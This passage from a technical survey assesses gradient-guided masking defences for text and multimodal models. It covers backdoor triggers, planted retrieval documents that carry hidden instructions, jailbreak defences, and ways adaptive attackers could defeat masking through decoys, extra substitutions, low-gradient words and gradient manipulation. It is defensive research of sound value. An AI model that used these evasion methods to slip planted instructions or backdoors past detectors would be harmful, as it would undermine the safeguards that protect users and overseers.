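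These advantages shrink when there are several triggers. On OLID, a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, AttDef without training data lowered the success of attacks by 61 points when they inserted one trigger word into each text, but by only 24 when they inserted three. Several triggers share the contribution, so each one stands out less. Li, Wu and colleagues suspect that unreliable scores for rare words in informal text also played a part, because AttDef worked better against several triggers on news items and film reviews.

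AttDef's lead over ONION, its main rival, also depends heavily on the kind of text. ONION removes words that make a sentence less probable under a language model. It lowered attack success by 44 points on average, four fewer than AttDef. ONION did better than AttDef on tweets and slightly better on news items, but it failed almost completely on long film reviews, where removing one word barely changes the probability of the whole text. AttDef's average lead comes mostly from those reviews.

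It is harder to tell how much of AttDef's effect comes from finding the triggers. Only 16% of the words on its lists were real triggers, and the lists contained 65% of the triggers. In one attack on film reviews, the list contained no triggers, yet using the training data increased the drop in attack success from 52 to 91 points. Either one of these figures is wrong, or masking many words that are not triggers also weakens a backdoor. A test with random masks would have helped settle this, but Li, Wu and colleagues do not report one.

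ELECTRA mainly helped by protecting clean texts. When the defence had no access to training data, clean accuracy on short film reviews fell by 1.8 points with ELECTRA's check and 7.4 points without it. The check helped little on long reviews because it flagged 93% of the clean ones. AttDef also handles only fixed, inserted triggers, not triggers that change from text to text.

### Documents written to be retrieved

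Many systems built on language models search a collection of documents, e-mails or web pages and pass the best matches to the model. An attacker who can add a document to the collection can hide instructions in it, but those instructions have no effect unless a search returns the document.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary queries to 11 standard collections never retrieved malicious text that had not been optimised for the search. They then split the planted text into the instructions and a short string of tokens that serves only to bring the document closer to the expected query. With as few as ten such tokens, the document appeared among the top results almost every time, even in collections of millions of documents.

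The search compares embeddings of whole texts. It ranks each document by

similarity = cos(E(query), E(document))

where E is the embedding model and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The attack therefore depends on a few tokens, as the image attacks did. Removing exactly those tokens would leave the unoptimised text, which ordinary queries did not retrieve.

Masking here depends almost entirely on locating the right tokens, so masking at random would be a poor substitute. For example, if a planted document has 200 tokens, ten of which secure its retrieval, masking ten tokens at random would miss all ten of those 59% of the time and hide only 0.5 of them on average.

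In principle, a defender could find the tokens by taking the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each token of the document. This is harder in practice than with a classifier. Many systems use a commercial embedding model that returns only the vector, so the defender cannot compute gradients. The score also depends on the query, which the defender does not know when adding a document to the collection, so the check would have to run on the top results of each search.

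Masking the tokens with the most influence on similarity could also push honest documents down the ranking. If an employee asks how to claim travel expenses, the words that bring up the right policy are probably "travel" and "expenses", and the defence could mask both. The defender would need to distinguish words that reflect a document's subject from words that someone chose only to match the query. Chang and colleagues tested several existing defences and found them insufficient to keep the planted text out of the results.

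## Attackers who know which words will be masked

Standard attacks such as TextFooler treat a masking defence as an ordinary classifier, so they find changes that the mask misses only by chance. An attacker who knows the masking rule can work out which words the defence will hide in each candidate text, and choose changes that still fool the classifier when those words are hidden. Almost all the evidence on such attackers is indirect for text classifiers.

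### What a fair test requires

The attacker should know everything about the defence except its random draws. That includes the classifier's weights, the number of masks and any thresholds. The attacker then looks for the altered text x′ that maximises

average over r of log P(wrong label | M(x′, r)), subject to Sim(x, x′) ≥ ε

Here r is the random draws and M(x′, r) is the text that remains after masking. The masking rule must run again for every candidate, because changing one word can change which words the rule selects.

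A detector such as GradMask gives the attacker two goals: a wrong label and a suspicion score below the threshold. One way to combine them is to maximise

log P(wrong label | x′) − λ × max(0, score − threshold)

where λ sets how heavily the search penalises detection.

An attacker can also target any step that runs before masking. AttDef, a defence against backdoor triggers, masks nothing unless ELECTRA finds a token that looks out of place. Li and colleagues report that when the trigger was a fluent sentence, "I watched this 3D movie," ELECTRA flagged only 61% of the news items containing it, so the other 39% went to the classifier unmasked.

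This attacker cannot easily rely on gradients. HotFlip, a gradient-based attack, estimates the effect of replacing token t with token v as (e_v − e_t)·∂L/∂e_t. If the defence has masked position t, the token there no longer affects the loss, so the gradient is zero and the estimate is useless. The attacker can instead try replacements, as TextFooler does, running the whole defence on each one and using an objective that accounts for the mask.

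To attack a random defence, an attacker needs to average scores over many random draws. An attacker with a copy of the system can also fix the draws while comparing candidates, so that differences in score come from the words, and then check the final text with fresh draws. RSMI's second vote would even help such an attacker, because it turns a small average advantage into a fairly reliable result for whichever side has it. Suppose there are two labels and each of the 50 masked copies independently gets the wrong one with probability 0.6. The majority is then wrong about 90% of the time, compared with about 6% if the probability is 0.4.

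A low success rate for an adaptive attack is, by itself, weak evidence that the defence works, because the attack may be badly designed. The attack should at minimum match TextFooler's success rate under the same limits on queries and altered words.

### More altered words than masks

Suppose k replacements are enough to fool a classifier and the defence masks M words. If the attacker makes k + M replacements of similar strength, masking can remove at most M of them, and the remaining k still produce the wrong label. The attacker therefore has to alter about one more word for each word the defence masks.

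TextFooler changed about nine words in a typical AG News item, and RSMI masks four tokens there when it uses RoBERTa. If the attacker has to change one more word for each masked token, it would need to change 13 of the item's 43 words, or 30%, before allowing for RSMI's noise. That is about the most that the benchmark *Searching for an Effective Defender* lets an attacker change. On a short review, the attacker may run out of words that can be replaced without changing the meaning.

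GradMLMD should be easier to defeat by replacing more words than needed to change the label, because it masks and refills one word at a time. Suppose a review has a logit of +1.0, a logit below zero gives the wrong label, and each replacement lowers the logit by 0.6. Two replacements bring it to −0.2, where a standard attack stops. Refilling either word with something like the original raises the logit to +0.4, so the label changes and the detector flags the text. A third replacement brings the logit to −0.8. Undoing any one of the three then raises it only to −0.2, so the label stays wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested GradMLMD only on texts from attacks that stop at the first wrong label. Yin and colleagues' far-boundary texts suggest that attackers can often go further with little loss of meaning.

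The closest measurements come from attacks that weren't designed with masking in mind, and the results are mixed. AttDef did much worse on tweets with three trigger words than on tweets with one, but Li and colleagues mainly blame unreliable scores for rare words.

Their results for the sentence trigger are also mixed. Without access to the training data, AttDef lowered the success of single-word triggers on short film reviews by an average of 60 percentage points, but lowered the success of the sentence trigger by only 23. Removing ELECTRA's check raised that reduction only to 28 points, so the check was not the main cause of the difference. On long reviews, however, AttDef lowered the success of the sentence trigger by 87 points, compared with 39 for five separate trigger words. The number of trigger words therefore matters less than it does in the simple calculation.

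Image attacks also suggest how an attacker could adapt to masking. Gradient Token Masking works because the attacks it was tested against depended on a few image tokens. The attackers optimised the images without a mask, so they had no reason to spread the attack's influence across more tokens. An attacker who averaged over masked copies of the image during optimisation would have a reason to spread it.

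Zhang and colleagues tested one attack that had to work from varying positions because its patch moved around the image. When the goal was to make the model output a particular string, the defence cut the success rate of the largest patches from 48% to 14% at one size and from 9% to 3% at another, so they kept almost a third of their success. Attacks with the same goal that used fixed patches or faint changes to the whole image kept at most about 5% of theirs. However, the moving patches were also several times wider than the fixed ones, and the defence stopped nearly all of them when the goal was to leak the user's text.

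### Altered words with small gradients

An attacker can also choose replacements that the gradient ranks low. This may seem self-defeating, because a small gradient suggests a small influence. But saliency measures the slope at the attacker's word, whereas the damage depends on the whole step from the original word:

change in loss = ∫₀¹ ∇L(e + s·d)·d ds

Here e is the original word's embedding and d is the step from it to the replacement's embedding. A replacement can push the model's output towards a wrong answer between e and e + d, even if the gradient at e + d is close to zero.

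For example, suppose each word contributes tanh(u) to the logit, where u measures how strongly the classifier responds to the word. A word with u = 0.5 contributes 0.46, and the slope there is 0.79. A second word with u = 3 contributes 0.995, and the slope there is 0.01. The second word contributes about twice as much, but its slope is about 80 times smaller. A rule that masked the word with the steepest slope would mask the first word and leave the second.

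BERT is much more complicated than this, but GradMask often missed the most influential word in clean AG News items. An attacker who knows the rule could look for replacements that GradMask would miss in the same way. It is not known whether enough suitable synonyms exist.

A similar weakness has been measured for images, where Gradient Token Masking let through far more of the attacks whose output began like a normal answer. Those attackers were not trying to exploit the scoring rule, but one who was could simply choose a target text that starts with the usual first word.

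Defensive Dual Masking has a simpler version of this problem because it masks rare words. To avoid the masking, an attacker needs only a word-frequency list and a filter that discards rare synonyms.

### Decoys

Masking a word can do harm if the word supports the correct label, as "superb" did in the toy review. An attacker could also plant decoys, words that have large gradients but little effect on the label, so that the defence masks them instead of the adversarial words.

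TextShield's correction rule looks especially exposed. Shen and colleagues treat a word as suspicious if its saliency R exceeds

β × (R_max − R_min) + R_min

and they get the best results with β at 0.4. If saliencies in a text range from 0.1 to 1.0, the threshold is 0.46, and TextShield replaces every word above it. Now suppose the attacker adds a decoy with a saliency of 5.0. The threshold rises to 2.06, so TextShield replaces the decoy and leaves all the other words alone. One decoy would be enough however many words the attacker had altered, although the text would still have to trigger or evade TextShield's separate detector.

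Other rules require the attacker to add more decoys. If the defence masks a fixed number of words, the attacker needs one decoy per mask. Token Highlighter shrinks a quarter of the prompt's tokens, so adding decoys also increases the number it shrinks. With n original tokens and d decoys, the decoys can account for all the shrunken tokens if d ≥ (n + d)/4, which means d ≥ n/3. A jailbreak prompt can easily grow by a third, but an attacker restricted to synonyms has much less room for decoys.

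LMAg's random draw offers some protection. If a text has 54 equally salient tokens and LMAg masks 11, each has a 20% chance of being masked. If the attacker makes ten tokens other than the altered word ten times as salient, the exponent of 0.6 gives them only four times the weight in the draw, and the altered word's chance of being masked falls to about 14%. A rule that always masked the 11 most salient tokens would mask those ten and only one of the other 44, so the altered word's chance would be about 2%.

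No published study has tested decoys against any of these defences. The argument depends on whether attackers can find words with high gradient attribution whenever they need them, which researchers have studied separately.

### Manipulating the gradients

The clearest demonstration that gradients can mislead comes from a different kind of attacker. To make a BERT classifier rank the first word as most important, Wang and colleagues merged it with a second network g, which they trained to minimise

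−1000 × (share of importance on the chosen words) − entropy of g's prediction

The entropy is highest when the second network, g, gives every label the same probability. The network therefore has almost no effect on the predictions, but its gradients are much larger than the original classifier's.

A function can be nearly constant and still be steep. For example, 0.01 × sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of zero, but its slope reaches 10. Integrated gradients are harder to manipulate because they add up the slopes along a path, and most of the rises and falls cancel, but manipulation can still succeed. When Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, integrated gradients ranked the first word top in 48% of film-review sentences, up from 3%. On a task with pairs of sentences, the figure rose only to 6%.

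The manipulation also affected the gradient norm, which masking defences use to choose words. When Wang and colleagues attacked the altered classifier with a version of HotFlip that replaces the token with the largest gradient norm, it mostly replaced irrelevant words. GradMask would probably mask the same words.

The attacker must control the model to carry out this attack. Wang and colleagues consider a developer who wants to hide a classifier's bias from auditors. Someone who can only submit texts cannot add a second network or retrain the first, so they must find words that shift the existing classifier's gradients and change its label while preserving the text's meaning. The experiment shows that accurate predictions do not ensure trustworthy gradients, but it does not show that synonyms can shift the gradients of an ordinary classifier.

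Other studies have changed only the input. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words so that several common attribution methods gave considerably different results while the predicted label stayed the same. All the models and methods they tested were vulnerable. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) produced images that misled both the classifier and the accompanying explanation.

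An attacker facing a masking defence must achieve the same combination as the image study, but under the tighter limits of the text study. The attack is also harder because the label must still be wrong after the mask has removed some words. These studies make decoys plausible but don't show how often they would work.

### The record of other defences

Defences that looked strong in their first tests have often failed against attacks designed for them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. To attack random defences, they optimised the average over many draws. Where a step had no usable gradient, they substituted a smooth approximation. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke another thirteen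 defences, even though the designers had tried to test them against tailored attacks.

The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Some attacks used gradients, while others used reinforcement learning, random search or human attackers. None of the defences used gradients to choose which tokens to mask, so the study is a warning about how defences are usually tested, but it isn't direct evidence against masking.

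Image defences against adversarial patches are a closer precedent. A patch, like a few altered words, concentrates the attack in a small part of the input. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, used a saliency map to find dense clusters of large gradients and removed those regions before classification. A related method, *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), damped regions where pixel values changed sharply. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) showed in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that simple attacks could easily break both defences when the attacker had full access.

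Hayes's defence shares the central assumption of gradient-guided masking, that the attacker's changes will stand out in the gradients even when the attacker knows the defender will check them. It is not an exact precedent, because an attacker can adjust a patch's pixels almost continuously but has to choose from a short list of words when changing text.

Methods for attacking through a cleaning step also exist for images. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) survey attacks and defences that use diffusion models, which generate or clean data by removing noise in steps. They list back-propagation through such a cleaning model, one segment at a time, among the image techniques that researchers could transfer to text. LMAg uses its language model for similar cleaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed found only four diffusion-based attacks on text, compared with eighteen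 on image classifiers.

### The strongest attackers in published tests

The main tests of gradient-guided masking and its closest relatives used standard attacks:

| Defence | Attacks in the main tests | System the attacker searched against |
|---|---|---|
| LMAg | TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, BERT-Attack, SememePSO | Defended classifier |
| RSMI | TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, with averaged scores visible | Defended classifier |
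| GradMask | TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, A2T | Undefended classifier |
| TextShield | TextFooler, PWWS, two genetic attacks, BERT-Attack | Undefended classifier |
| GradMLMD | TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, DeepWordBug | Undefended classifier |
| Defensive Dual Masking | TextFooler, BERT-Attack, TextBugger, DeepWordBug | Apparently the undefended classifier |
| AttDef | Word and sentence triggers planted in training | None; the triggers are fixed |
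| Token Highlighter | Six jailbreak methods | Apparently the undefended chatbot |
| Gradient Token Masking | Altered images, some with altered prompts | Undefended model |

Among the text classifiers, LMAg and RSMI faced the hardest tests because the attack's search could react to the masking, but those attacks did not exploit the rule for choosing which words to mask. Attackers who adapted to Token Highlighter, or who designed images around Gradient Token Masking, did better than the attacks in the table. Extending Gradient Token Masking to adaptive attackers is left for future work.

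TextShield's accuracy varied widely between attacks, even when none was adapted to it. With BERT on AG News, it correctly labelled about 90% of the ready-made texts from TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attacks, but only 63% of those from BERT-Attack. Shen and colleagues had even trained the detector on examples of BERT-Attack, whereas they tested each of the other attacks on a detector that had not been trained on it. Some BERT-Attack texts may have changed in meaning, as the human check of whether labels still applied covered only the other four attacks. TextShield was also worse at detecting attacks that rewrite whole sentences, with F1 scores on AG News between 77% and 81% for two such attacks, compared with 90% to 95% for attacks on single words.

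### How defenders reply

Zhang and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack on GradMLMD would take a lot of resources and might fail. Their language model has learned the patterns of normal text, so refilling the masked words moves an altered text back towards normal wording. To escape detection, the attacker needs a text that already fits those patterns, which Zhang and colleagues think conflicts with fooling the classifier.

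A text can have normal wording and still get a wrong label, since a classifier with 94% clean accuracy mislabels 6% of ordinary texts. The attacker must find such a text with a given meaning and ensure that the label is still wrong after the masked words are refilled. That may be difficult, and an experiment would be needed to show how difficult.

A standard attack on RSMI takes a modest number of queries. Moon and colleagues report that TextFooler's average rose from 588 queries per film review against the undefended RoBERTa classifier to 1,917 against RSMI, and from 353 to 530 on AG News. An adaptive attacker who queried the system 50 times for each candidate text and averaged the results would need about 96,000 queries per film review. A public service could notice or block that many queries on one text, but an attacker with a copy of the system would need only enough computing power to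 run them.

Defenders can also keep the gradients secret. An attacker who sees only labels and scores can't compute saliency directly, and deleting words one at a time is a poor substitute because the words with the largest deletion effects are often not those with the largest gradients. The attacker could train a substitute classifier on similar data and use its gradients, but in Jin and colleagues' tests, adversarial film reviews transferred poorly between undefended models. However, Ivankay and colleagues found that their changes to attributions also worked on models and attribution methods the attacker did not know. Secrecy doesn't protect a defence that uses an openly available model or masks words by frequency.

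Moon and colleagues expect that publishing RSMI may lead to attacks aimed at it, and note that stronger attacks have typically broken earlier defences. They consider the guarantee from RSMI's noise an advantage over those defences, but the published radius is too large and does not cover changes to the set of words the system masks.

Random masking protects better when the attacker cannot influence which words are likely to be masked, as with RanMASK. Choosing masks by gradient removes part of that protection. RSMI draws its masks at random from a group of salient words, so an attacker who keeps the altered words out of that group does not need to predict which words will be masked.
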